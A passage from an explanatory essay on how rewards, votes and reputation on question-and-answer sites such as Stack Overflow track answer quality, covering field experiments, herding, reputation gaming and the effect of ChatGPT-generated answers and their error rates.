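People who receive help may want to pass it on out of gratitude, start to feel that they belong to the community, or get into the habit of visiting. The effect persisted over twelve weeks, which fits belonging and habit better than short-lived gratitude.

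Missing data weaken the result somewhat. The team lost 32.8% of the comparison group but only 28.5% of the users assigned two upvotes, mainly because questions were deleted. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing users, the effect of two upvotes on answering could lie between −1.2 and +2.9 percentage points. The effect of one upvote stays positive, between 0.9 and 2.8 points. Wachs and colleagues did not measure the quality of what users later wrote.

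### Upvotes at random: answers

Jiang's experiment did measure quality. It ran on Stack Overflow from August 2023 to January 2024, after ChatGPT's release, and rewarded answers with upvotes. Jiang first created several accounts and answered programming questions until each account had enough reputation to vote. Every day, Jiang collected answers from three days earlier, left out any that had disappeared or had a negative score, and gave one upvote each to a random half of the users who wrote them. Of the 12,182 users in the study, 6,024 received an upvote. Most users in the study had contributed little, and the median user had written four answers and had 51 reputation points.

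Within three weeks, 26.1% of the users without an experimental upvote had posted another answer. The upvote raised that share by 4.2 percentage points, or about 16%. The gap was just as wide after four months, so the upvote did not merely prompt people to answer sooner. The effect on the number of answers is less certain. Jiang's introduction gives about 6%, which matches an analysis that limits the influence of very prolific users. Simple counts give about 16%.

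Jiang then compared the later answers of the 3,327 users who posted again within three weeks. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from Jiang's standard errors.

| Average for each user's later answers | Typical level | Difference with an upvote | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted by the asker | 11.8% | −0.3 points | −2.1 to +1.5 points |
| Score | 0.15 | +0.01 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
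| Length in words | 164 | −5 | −14 to +5 |
| Pieces of code | 2.7 | +0.03 | −0.2 to +0.3 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The ranges rule out a collapse in quality but not a modest decline, since the acceptance rate could have fallen by nearly a fifth. Acceptance and score are also quality signals, so they would not reflect any error that askers and voters missed.

A steady average could also result from two changes that cancel out. In Jiang's study, the upvote brought back people with slightly weaker records, and they improved slightly more on their own past answers than the comparison group did, but neither difference was large enough to distinguish from chance.

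These results do not contradict the model in which a flat reward for every answer leads people to write faster. A surprise upvote does not change the rules, so careful and careless answers still earn what they did before. The experiment shows how people respond to a little encouragement, and they might respond differently to a permanent change in the reward for each answer.

Jiang also tried to find out why people want points, which bring recognition and, at set thresholds, privileges. If privileges were what mattered, an upvote that carried users over a threshold should make them less keen to answer, because the next privilege would be further away. Instead, those users became 4.0 percentage points more likely to answer. Users whom the upvote brought within ten points of a threshold became 5.5 percentage points more likely to answer, but the difference between the two groups could be due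 to chance.

Jiang then fitted a model to the data and simulated removing each motive. Without the wish for recognition, the number of contributors fell to 26% of its normal level, while without privileges it fell only to 84%. In another simulation, giving an extra upvote to high-quality answers raised the number of contributors by 25%. However, in Jiang's model an answer takes a given person the same effort whatever its length, so the model can be used to predict how many people will answer, but not whether they would put less care into each answer.

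The upvote also made people more likely to vote on other people's posts. It raised the share who upvoted somebody else's post within three weeks by 2.7 percentage points, from 37.0%, and the share who downvoted one by 1.1 points, from 5.5%. This may help quality if people read the posts before voting, because it would mean slightly more checking.

### Followers and likes

*When Recognition Outweighs Popularity* (White, 2025) describes a third field experiment, in which Mengxia Zhang and co-authors randomly gave extra upvotes or extra followers to 1,696 Zhihu users and tracked them for 303 days. Users who got extra upvotes wrote more, longer and better answers for more than three months. Extra followers brought no comparable increase, and some users who were already prominent or very active contributed less. White suggests that an upvote rewards a particular answer, while a follower rewards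 the person, who may then feel there is less left to gain.

A language model graded the quality of nearly 13,000 answers, so the study didn't use votes to measure the effect of votes. But the upvotes also made answers longer, so the finding depends on the model not giving answers higher grades just for being longer.

Approval had a less welcome effect on a large Japanese site. Goto and Tsuru (2025), in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, studied what happened when the site let users thank each other with publicly visible tokens and, three months later, exchange those tokens for money coupons. They compared users with public social media profiles, who they assumed cared more about approval, to users who had no such profiles. To hold the subject matter constant, they looked at questions posted before each change that were still open for answers afterwards.

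Goto and Tsuru scored each answer for toxicity by how closely its words resembled those in posts that moderators had removed. Relative to the other group's answers, the approval-seekers' answers became more toxic by 0.22 standard deviations after the tokens appeared, and by 0.49 after the tokens became worth money. Toxicity rose only when the site's top page displayed toxic posts that had received likes, which suggests that people took those likes as a sign of general approval. But the users who became more toxic received fewer likes overall, even though they won likes from one another. One kind of quality therefore suffered even though the site rewarded popularity and did not pay for volume.

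### Paying for better answers

Google Answers was an unusual place to test the effect of payment, because askers set their own price and the site chose who could answer. For *Knowledge Market Design*, Yan Chen, Teck-Hua Ho and Yong-Mi Kim posted 100 real questions there in 2005, taken from a public library's reference service. They offered $20 in one group, $30 in another, and $20 plus a promised $10 tip in the other two. In one of the tip groups, the tip depended on the answer being good.

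The site's paid answerers, known as Researchers, produced 75 usable answers. Eight graduate students trained in reference work rated each answer without seeing its price or its author's name.

Neither a higher price nor the promise of a tip had a significant effect on quality. The study's better-known finding, that a higher price brings a longer answer, is clear only in 125 answers from the site's archive and when those are combined with the answers to these 75 questions. Among the 75 alone, each extra dollar went with about 7 more words, with a standard error of 23. Ordinary askers had set the archive prices and probably offered more for questions that needed long answers, so the money may not have caused the length.

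Higher payments may have made questions more likely to get an answer. The study's appendix lists usable answers to 23 of the 25 questions priced at $30 and 17 of the 25 priced at $20. With so few questions, the gap could be luck, but it fits the general pattern that rewards have more effect on whether people answer than on how well they answer.

An experiment by Harper and colleagues in 2008 found that paying more did bring better answers. Chen, Ho and Kim suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Harper's raters were English undergraduates, who may have been more impressed by length. They also judged each answer together with the free comments other users had left below it. Only the official answerer was paid, so comments should not count when measuring the effect of payment.

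Chen, Ho and Kim also found that Researchers with higher past ratings gave better answers, which supports using past ratings to choose whom to trust. It is harder to tell whether wanting a high rating made those Researchers more careful, because they may have just been better at the job.

*The incentive structure in an online information market* analysed about 52,000 answers by 523 Researchers and found that the expectation of a tip was the main predictor of participation. For frequent answerers, comments and ratings came next, while occasional answerers cared more about the price. Tips therefore seem to have influenced whether people took part, even though a promised tip had no measurable effect on answer quality.

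### When pay displaces the wish to help

Payment could do more harm on a site that depends on volunteers, because it may displace their own wish to help, an effect economists call "crowding out". Richard Titmuss made a version of this argument about blood donors in *The Gift Relationship* (1970).

A volunteer whose wish to help is worth 5 will write an answer that takes 4 in effort. If the site offers a payment of 1 that makes answering feel like a badly paid job and cuts the wish to help to 2, the total motivation falls to 3 and the volunteer stops. A payment of 3 would have brought the total to 5 and kept the volunteer answering. But if the site later withdrew the payment and the wish to help did not recover, the volunteer would stop. Payment can therefore raise contributions while it lasts and still leave a site worse off after it ends.

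In May 2016, Zhihu began letting users sell tickets to live talks, while answers remained unpaid. Wang, Li and Hui (2022), in *Monetary Incentives and Knowledge Spillover*, matched users who hosted talks with similar users who did not, and compared how each group's free answers changed. In the short run, hosts wrote between 9.4% and 40.8% more free answers than non-hosts, depending on the analysis, with no significant change in quality.

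The likely reason is that good free answers advertise the speaker, and people will not buy a ticket to hear somebody they have never heard of. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) notes in its summary of the research that free contributions increased both the audience a speaker could attract and the price of a ticket. A speaker who posted many careless answers would have gained little. Paying people directly for posts, as Quora later did for questions, gives them no such reason to be careful.

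Hosts contributed more only relative to non-hosts, since activity was declining in both groups. According to HKUST, monthly contributions fell by 18.3% among the 2,240 hosts over the study period and by 32.8% among 4,467 non-hosts. Hosting was also voluntary, and matching can account for hosts' past activity but not for any plans they already had to build a following.

In the long run, the effect turned negative for people who hosted talks only briefly, and they gave fewer free answers than the comparison group. Among lasting hosts, the effect shrank but stayed positive for longer. Wang and colleagues treat this pattern as possible crowding out. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who have stopped selling talks no longer need the publicity.

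The clearest case of damage comes from open-source software. Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, studied a programme that paid members of the public for reporting bugs, using the Java programming language's community as a comparison for Python's. After the payments began, Python's core members reported fewer bugs. They also wrote fewer proposals for improving the language, although the programme had never paid for these. The total number of proposals fell, as did the related changes to the code. If a question-and-answer site paid newcomers to post, its most experienced volunteers might similarly do less of the unpaid work that nobody else can do well.

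Google Answers shows that payment and social motives can also coexist. *How social motivation enhances economic activity and incentives in the Google Answers* knowledge market, a study of about 500 Researchers and more than 70,000 questions, found that comments from other users, as well as price and tips, helped explain who took part. However, those Researchers had signed up for paid work from the start, so there was less volunteering for payment to displace.

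Some ways of encouraging people to contribute improve both the quantity and the quality of what they write. In *Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2018) invited academic experts to comment on Wikipedia articles. Experts were 13% more interested when the invitation mentioned a personal benefit, such as citations of their work, as well as the public benefit. Matching articles more closely to the experts' own research increased both the quantity and the quality of contributions. Unlike a payment for each post, which rewards good and bad contributions alike, closer matching makes good contributions easier to write.

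The firmest conclusion is that small signs of approval lead people to contribute more, since upvotes did so in all three field experiments. Other rewards usually raise activity too, at least for a time. What happens to quality depends on what people have to do to earn the reward. Zhihu's hosts needed a good reputation to sell tickets, and the quality of their free answers didn't fall, while the Japanese site gave tokens for whatever other users liked. None of these experiments permanently changed a site's reward for each answer and then had experts check the results, so the prediction that a flat reward per answer lowers quality remains untested.

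## How votes and reputation stop tracking quality

Jiang's experiment could not detect errors that voters and askers missed. How much gets past them depends partly on how many people vote.

### Too few voters

Suppose a question has two answers, one good and one poor. Each reader upvotes the good one with probability 0.6 and the poor one with probability 0.4. If ten people read each answer, the good one gets more votes about 76% of the time. If only three people read each, this falls to about 54%.

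With n readers per answer, the good answer leads when the number of readers who upvote it plus the number who don't upvote the poor one is more than n. Each of these choices has a probability of 0.6, so the chance that the good answer leads is the chance of getting more than n heads in 2n tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

| Readers per answer | Good answer leads | Tie | Poor answer leads |
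|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 13% |
| 3 | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Extra answers do more damage than the table suggests, because each answer gets fewer readers and more poor answers can come top by luck. If thirty readers divide evenly among three answers, one of them good, the good one comes top 71% of the time (with ties settled at random). If they divide evenly among ten answers, again with one good one, it comes top only 24% of the time. A reward that brings in more answers but no more voters can therefore weaken the ranking even if the good answer is still there.

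Many answers on Stack Overflow get very few votes. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* (Wang, German and colleagues, 2021) studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 reputation points and more than a year on the site. For the median user, 35% of answers earned no points, and 62% earned at most 10 points, the value of one upvote. These were fairly successful contributors, so newcomers' answers probably do worse.

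Scores based on fewer votes are noisier, even if every voter is honest and careful. This is regressional failure, and a site can correct for it by giving little weight to a one-vote lead.

### Votes that follow votes

The table assumes that readers vote independently, but on a real page they can see the current score before they vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much this matters by randomly altering the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site where users rate each other's comments. Aral explained in MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* that they had to alter the ratings at random because a high score could come either from high quality or from earlier positive votes leading to more.

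An early upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. An early downvote had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. Herding on that site therefore pushed scores up more than down. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that a score depends on which votes came first as well as on what people think of the comment.

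Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar test that Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran on Reddit. Every two minutes for five months, their program found the newest post and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. They checked the scores of 93,019 posts four days later and found that the single vote made a big difference.

In the example of the two answers, if an early upvote on the poor answer raises every later reader's chance of upvoting it by 32%, that chance goes from 0.40 to about 0.53. With ten readers each, the good answer then leads 54% of the time instead of 76%, without counting the early upvote itself. Cutting the number of readers per answer from ten to three would do about as much harm. If the early upvote is counted too, the good answer leads only 36% of the time.

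Neither experiment took place on a question-and-answer site. Herding may be weaker among programmers, who can run the code and see if it works. But Stack Overflow puts the highest-scoring answers first, so an early upvote brings an answer more readers and also makes it look better to them. Anyone who downvotes an answer to correct an undeserved upvote also loses a reputation point.

A planted upvote is an example of causal failure because it raises an answer's score without changing the text. Herding also makes the noise from having few votes harder to remove. Independent errors cancel out as more people vote, but voters who copy an early mistake add to it.

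Herding seems able to distort a ranking only up to a point. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* discusses an experiment with an artificial music market. The researchers measured a song's quality by how well it did when listeners chose independently. When listeners could influence each other, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but "almost any other result is possible".

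### What reputation adds up

Voters on a single page are at least comparing answers to the same question. Reputation adds up votes from different questions over many years, so it also depends on how long people have been on the site and how popular their subjects are.

Suppose two equally skilled people have each written 60 answers, the median number among the users Wang and colleagues studied, and each answer gains one upvote a year. The one who wrote theirs ten years ago now has 6,000 points from those votes, enough to edit anybody's posts and vote to close questions, while the one who wrote theirs last year has 600 and can do neither.

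Wang and colleagues found, using data released in March 2017, that 78.5% of users had earned more than half their points from upvotes on answers, while 13.8% had earned more than half from upvotes on questions. In a sample of 50,000 users with between 100 and 1,000 points, 22% had earned more than half from upvotes on questions. A question upvote now earns twice as many points as it did then, so the last two shares are probably higher today.

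Users also earn points very unevenly across their posts. The median user had earned 12% of their reputation from one answer and 29% from their top five. One user had earned 89% of their 38,202 points from a single question with 6,808 upvotes. The most upvoted answer in the study had 27,928 upvotes, which Wang and colleagues convert into at least 279,280 points, more than all but 105 users had in total. That is probably an overestimate, because the site limits how many points a user can earn from votes in a day.

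For the users with the most reputation, the total largely reflects how many days they reached the daily limit of 200 points. Someone who reaches it every day gains 73,000 points a year, whether their answers attract twenty upvotes a day or a hundred. Jon Skeet was the first user to pass a million points. Without the limit, the 374,173 upvotes on Skeet's answers at that point would have been worth about 3.7 million.

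Wang and colleagues consider reputation more reliable at higher scores, because the share of points that comes from answers rises until users have about 40,000 points and then levels off. This shows that people with high scores are mostly answerers, but not that their answers are right. The study included no separate test of anyone's expertise, and asking a question that thousands of programmers need may take some expertise too.

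High scores can therefore come from skill, one very popular post, or years of daily activity. This is extremal failure, which *Embedded Agency* compares to extrapolating beyond known data. Wang and colleagues suggest that Stack Overflow evaluate expertise with a "v-index", a version of the h-index that counts answers and upvotes instead of papers and citations. One user in the study had 1,156 points, 72% of them from one answer with 84 upvotes. Of that user's nine answers, three had no upvotes and two had only one, so the v-index could not be higher than 4. The v-index still tends to rise with volume, though. Its correlation with the number of answers a person has written is 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

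A study of men's and women's scores shows more clearly how much reputation depends on volume. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) guessed users' gender from their names and countries. Among people who had answered questions since 2017, women averaged 973 points and men 1,529, but women had also written fewer answers, an average of 20.2 against men's 29.6. Dividing points by answers gives about 48 points per answer for women and 52 for men, so most of the gap disappears.

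Amendola and colleagues took questions that both a man and a woman had answered and had five language models pick the best answer from the text alone. The models picked a man's answer when the asker had accepted a woman's almost as often as the reverse, with a difference of at most 1.7 percentage points. Amendola and colleagues conclude that the answers were equally good and that the reputation gap between men and women comes mainly from how much people post. Activity may not explain all of the gap, because men's answers also had slightly higher average scores.

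In the same study, askers accepted the longest answer 63% of the time and the answer from the author with the highest reputation 56% of the time. Questions in this part of the study had just over two answers on average, so choosing at random would give a little under half in both cases. Longer answers may be better, and so may those by experienced authors. But if informative answers only happen to be long, as in the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, padding an answer would make it more likely to be accepted without making it better.

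Amendola and colleagues cite earlier research that found Stack Overflow users more likely to upvote posts by authors with high reputation, regardless of quality. If so, a user's reputation score partly reflects the reputation they already had.

### Cheating for points

The problems described so far can happen on a site where nobody cheats. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied how people cheat by searching two of the network's discussion sites for "voting ring" in March 2018 and reading a random 1,697 of the 8,551 results. Only 74 described a way of cheating. Voting rings were the most common, as would be expected given the search term.

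*Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2024) lists four schemes for gaming reputation, while an earlier version from 2021 lists six. Four of the six in the earlier version raise the cheating user's own reputation.

Voting rings can operate under a single question or across many. One complaint was about students at one university who had created dozens of accounts. Some accounts posted terrible questions, others answered them with mostly plagiarised text, and then they all voted for one another.

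In bounty gaming, users exploit the 50 to 500 points that an asker can offer for an answer. The asker may give the points to a friend instead of to whoever wrote the best answer. In one reported case, a newcomer posted a near copy of somebody else's answer hours before the deadline and had it accepted within minutes. An asker can also offer a bounty so that friends will upvote the question, and gain more points from the upvotes than they offered.

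Badge hunting can involve several people working together to earn a badge for one of them. Stack Overflow gives its Reversal badge for an answer that scores at least 20 on a question that scores −5 or lower, so a group can downvote one member's question and upvote another member's answer to it. Edit gaming means making trivial changes to other people's posts for 2 points each. But Stack Overflow limits the points a user can earn from edits to 1,000, and only 0.2% of the users Wang and colleagues studied had earned most of their points that way.

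The remaining two schemes hurt other people. In revenge voting, users downvote someone's posts to settle a grudge, and in a "closing ring" a group works together to get someone's questions closed.

The company has been looking for such schemes almost from the start. Stack Overflow's *More voting anomalies* (2009) announced that the company could automatically detect sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that one person runs under other names. The company would delete any sockpuppets used for voting and cancel votes that fell too far outside normal patterns. The announcement did not explain the checks, because the company did not want "users optimizing around the various checks". If the company published its tests, cheats would learn to stay just within the limits.

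Mazloomzadeh and colleagues therefore had to build their own detectors from public data, which don't show who voted for whom. Their first algorithm, which looks for rings, links pairs of users who have answered each other's questions. This gave a network of 21,072 people. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method, then divides the network into groups with more links among their members than chance would produce. The detector flags groups that are cut off from everyone else and behave suspiciously, for example by accepting every answer they give each other or by posting nearly identical questions. The most accurate version looked for groups whose members had answered each other at least eight times, always within 24 hours. It found 37 groups with 111 members in total.

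The second algorithm looks for sudden jumps in reputation. Active users gained about 15 points on average between two releases of the site's data, three months apart. The strictest version of the algorithm flagged 1,858 people who gained more than 130 times that average, or roughly 2,000 points.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had no list of known cheats to test the algorithms on, so they checked whether Stack Overflow had cancelled votes that the flagged users had received. In the table, precision is the share of flagged users with cancelled votes. Recall, estimated from samples, is the share of users with cancelled votes whom the algorithm flagged.

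| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rings: frequent answers within 24 hours | 73% | 89% |
| Rings: nearly identical questions | 41% | 77% |
| Jumps: loosest threshold | 61% | 84% |
| Jumps: strictest threshold | 87% | 89% |

These figures probably overstate how well the algorithms identify fraud. Votes also disappear when a voter closes their account, or when an admirer upvotes many of one author's posts in a short time. Wachs and colleagues upvoted questions at random in 2022 and later deleted the accounts they had used to vote. The people who had asked those questions lost the points, so they would have counted as frauds under this test even though they had done nothing wrong. Someone who receives thousands of votes is also more likely to have some from accounts that later closed, so the second algorithm could score well just by finding the busiest users.

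The comparison with simpler methods may be unfair too. Flagging everyone whose reputation had risen more than average had a precision of only 7%. But Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for cancelled votes in three months of those users' histories, and seem to have searched the entire histories of the users their own algorithms flagged.

Even if every cancelled vote was fraudulent, the amounts were small. Among users the first algorithm flagged, those with cancelled votes had lost an average of 260 points and had an average reputation of 5,501. For the second algorithm, the figures were 147 and 19,190. The cancelled points were worth about 5% of reputation in the first group and less than 1% in the second. However, the worst offenders may be missing because Stack Overflow removes banned users from its data, and nobody knows how many rings escape detection. The evidence shows that adversarial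 failure happens, but it gives no strong reason to think that cheating accounts for much of the reputation on the site.

### Why a noisy signal can still be worth having

In the example with only three readers per answer, the good answer still led three times as often as the poor one. A later visitor who starts with the answer that has more votes, and picks at random when they tie, will try the good one first 68% of the time, compared with 50% without votes. If trying the poor answer first wastes ten minutes, the six early readers' votes would save a thousand visitors about 30 hours in total.

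Accepted answers also match other people's judgments more often than chance. Amendola and colleagues asked workers with jobs in information technology to choose between the two answers to each of 184 questions, without seeing who had written them. The workers' choice matched the accepted answer 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The workers often disagreed with each other, with agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so part of their mismatch with askers may come from questions that have no clear best answer.

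Aral draws a similar conclusion from the herding experiment. In *Views you can use?* (2013), Aral says the team wants to keep crowd ratings, but wants people to design them with a better understanding of how they work and fewer incentives for manipulation.

Votes are probably more reliable for comparing answers on one page than reputation is for comparing people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect if the errors in a measure follow a bell curve, so the danger lies in measures where huge errors are common. Answers on the same page share a subject and an audience, so a popular topic raises the votes on all of them. Comparing authors' reputations doesn't cancel out the effect of popular topics in this way, and one famous post can earn more reputation than years of careful answers.

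All of this assumes that voters can tell good answers from poor ones at least slightly more often than not. If the poor answer is longer or sounds more confident, each reader might upvote it with probability 0.6 and the good one with probability 0.4. The poor answer would then lead 54% of the time with three readers per answer and 93% of the time with thirty, so more voters would make the ranking worse.

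## How machine-generated answers weaken the signals

Voters are most likely to favour a wrong answer when it reads well. Stack Overflow used to have fairly few such answers, because a person who could write four tidy paragraphs and a block of code about an obscure error usually knew something about it. A language model can write an answer like that in seconds for someone who knows nothing about the error, but checking whether the answer is right still takes about as long as before.

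*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how long it takes to check an answer. The researchers put 517 Stack Overflow questions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and labelled the faults in each answer sentence by sentence. This took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer. An ordinary voter would need less time, since the labelling also covered wordiness and completeness. In a separate test, 12 programmers, most of them students, had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They spent about two minutes on each answer. Although they could run the code and search the documentation, they failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time.

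In the earlier example, a contributor spent an hour answering questions and took two minutes to find each one. If a language model writes the answers, that contributor can post 30 in an hour. Checking all 30 would take someone else twelve and a half hours at 25 minutes each.

### How much polish is worth as evidence

Suppose 30% of the people answering are experts. Experts write polished answers 90% of the time, and everyone else manages it 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a polished answer comes from an expert:

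(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

Now give everyone else a language model, so that 85% of their answers are polished too:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.865 ≈ 31%

A reader who ignored the writing would guess a 30% chance that an answer came from an expert. Polished writing used to more than double the odds of finding an expert, and now it adds about one percentage point. The experts write as they did before, but their good writing no longer distinguishes them because other people's writing has caught up.

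Bad writing also becomes a weaker sign that the author is not an expert. The chance that an unpolished answer comes from an expert rises from 5% to 22%, because unpolished answers become rare and those from non-experts decline more sharply than those from experts.

The example so far assumes that everyone writes the same number of answers. If the language model also lets non-experts post three times as many, experts write only 12.5% of all answers, and the chance that a polished answer comes from an expert falls to 13%.

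Something similar has happened to employers on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs with a cover letter. A letter tailored to the job used to suggest a capable worker. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the site gave some workers a tool that wrote the letters for them. The letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between how closely a letter matched the post and whether the employer replied immediately fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers turned to workers' past jobs on the site instead.

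In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate the extreme case, in which written applications give no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Reputation is the closest thing to a work history on a question-and-answer site. If readers react as those employers did, they will rely more on an author's score just as machine-generated answers make that score easier to build up. Readers may also react more slowly than employers, because an employer who hires badly loses money and finds out, whereas someone who copies a subtly wrong answer may never connect it with the bug that appears months later.

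### The ban of 5 December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Stack Overflow banned answers written with it on 5 December. By 6 December, more than a million people had used the chatbot, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers* (2022).

Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' announcement. They considered ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers too low, but their main complaint was that the wrong answers "typically look like they might be good" and take almost no effort to produce, and that many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Volunteers could have dealt with the wrong answers much more easily if they had looked bad.

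The moderators promised to penalise anyone they believed to be using ChatGPT, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". This spared them from having to show that each answer was wrong, which takes an expert's knowledge and perhaps those 25 minutes. A user who posts a dozen formal little essays in an hour is easy to notice, though the rule seems harsh on one whose answers are correct. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SOGPTSpotter*, write that the volume of answers essentially overloaded the volunteers who maintained the site's standards.

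The moderators called the policy temporary, but it was still in force after the company launched its own AI Assist feature, as Futurism's *Stack Underflow* points out. It also never covered the whole network. A contributor to the Python forum thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* explains that each site debated the matter separately and that many followed Stack Overflow. The policy left open how sure a moderator had to be before acting on a suspicion, and in 2023 that question led to a strike.

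### How often the answers are wrong

The moderators had no measured error rate in December 2022. The following year, Kabir and colleagues measured one for the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model. They found at least one error in 52% of its 517 answers. Some errors were small, such as a misused term, so many of the faulty answers would probably still have given a reader some help.

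Just over half of the faulty answers reflected a misunderstanding of the question or a concept in it. Code errors appeared in 28% of the faulty answers, and were seldom the kind that a computer reports straight away. Of these errors, only 2% were in syntax, nearly half were in the program's logic, and another 39% came from using the wrong function or one that didn't exist. Ma and colleagues show an answer that explains in three numbered steps how to undo a change in the version-control program Git, using the command "git delete commit". Git has no such command, so anyone who tries it will find out immediately, but a logic error such as a wrong stopping condition in a loop can go unnoticed for a long time.

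The error rate also varied with a question's popularity and age. It was 45% for the site's most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed, and 47% for questions posted before ChatGPT's release and 58% for those posted after. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to how much training data the model had on each topic. This is awkward for the site because the model was most reliable on questions that people had probably already answered well.

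ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer than the human ones and more formal. The human answers used more tentative phrases like "I guess" and warned more often about side effects. Hedges are useful because they show readers where an author is unsure, which leaves readers with less to check themselves.

The 12 programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. That figure is high partly because Kabir and colleagues had picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, so choosing at random would give about 63%. Votes from people like these would still usually put the human answer first. The reversal described earlier, in which more voters make the ranking worse, did not happen in this small test, but the participants had been asked to check the answers, unlike most people who vote in passing.

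GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Kabir and colleagues gave its successor, GPT-4, 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly, and GPT-4 answered 6 correctly. More recent measurements come from rather different tests.

*Between the Commits* (2026) is probably the study closest to a question-and-answer site. It examined what two coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, told a developer in long working sessions on one piece of software. At least one part was inaccurate in 23.0% of Claude's responses and 21.6% of Codex's, and about 8% of responses had two or more inaccurate parts. Explanations of how something works and diagnoses of why it failed, which most resemble Stack Overflow answers, were wrong about 10% of the time. An AI system scored the responses, and a human researcher who rechecked 400 of its verdicts agreed with between 93% and 98% of them, depending on the kind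 of statement.

Models do better on exactly specified tasks than on recalling facts. *CodeAssay* (2026) gave seven models 185 programming tasks and ran their code against hidden tests. The share of tasks solved ranged from 77.3%, by GPT-4o-mini, to 98.9%. On the short factual questions about computing in *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), OpenAI's o3 averaged 62.1, compared with 50.7 for the older GPT-4o.

*UQ* (2025) used questions that nobody on the Stack Exchange network had answered. Models proposed answers, other models screened them, and 144 questions had an answer that passed. People were able to check 91 of these answers and found 10 correct. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones would presumably solve more. Still, most of the checked answers were wrong despite passing an automatic screen, and it took people who knew the subject to establish that.

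These tests differ too much to give a trend. But a current coding assistant that is wrong somewhere in a bit over a fifth of its responses is a different proposition from a chatbot that was wrong in half.

### When one more answer helps

A machine-generated answer is worth having if it saves readers more time than it takes them to deal with it. Suppose a right answer saves a reader S minutes and the reader spends c minutes checking. If the answer is wrong, the reader fails to notice with probability m and loses L minutes to the consequences. With p as the chance that the answer is right, the average gain is

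pS − c − (1 − p)mL

For illustration, if S = 20, L = 60, c = 2, and m = 0.39, the value for the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' test, the gain is negative below an accuracy of about 59% and positive above it.

The Bayes example gives a similar result if the reader wants a right answer rather than an expert. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time and, before language models, everyone else is right 40% of the time, whether or not they write well. A polished answer is then right 73% of the time. The last column below shows how often a polished answer is right once 85% of non-experts' answers are polished and non-experts are as accurate as the model they use.

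| Accuracy of machine-generated answers | Reader's average gain per answer | Chance that a polished answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | −4.6 minutes | 61% |
| 65% | +2.8 minutes | 73% |
| 77% | +8.0 minutes | 81% |
| 95% | +15.8 minutes | 93% |

The top row uses the accuracy that Kabir and colleagues found, and at that level the ban looks sensible. The accuracy in the third row is close to the share of fully accurate responses in *Between the Commits*. In that row, a reader who trusts any polished answer does better than before language models existed, even though readers can tell almost nothing from polish about who wrote the answer. Losing a signal doesn't have to harm readers if the answers it used to sort have all become good.

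That depends heavily on whether readers can spot the remaining errors. If better models make subtler mistakes and readers miss all of them, the gain at 77% accuracy drops from 8 minutes to slightly below zero.

An answer's value also depends on what the reader would have done without it. A correct answer doesn't save the reader 20 minutes if an equally good one already appears above it, or if the reader could have asked the same model. In those cases S is close to zero, and the reader still spends time checking the extra answer. A person can usefully add to a model's answer by checking it, for instance by running the code and reporting what happened. According to the moderators, most of those posting model answers in December 2022 were not doing this.

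### How askers' and answerers' posts changed

If language models let people without much expertise write plausible answers, users who previously asked questions and seldom answered them should start answering more. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, looked for this shift in Stack Overflow data from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release (30 November 2021 to 29 November 2023).

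They sorted 926,739 people by their posts in the first of those years. Among users with at least ten posts, habitual askers posted at least 80% questions, and habitual answerers posted at least 80% answers. A small mixed group did both, and the remaining 95% had posted too little to classify.

For each group, Kim and colleagues fitted an interrupted time series. This method draws a straight line through the weeks before an event, extends it past the event, and compares what happened with the extension. For one group the equation is

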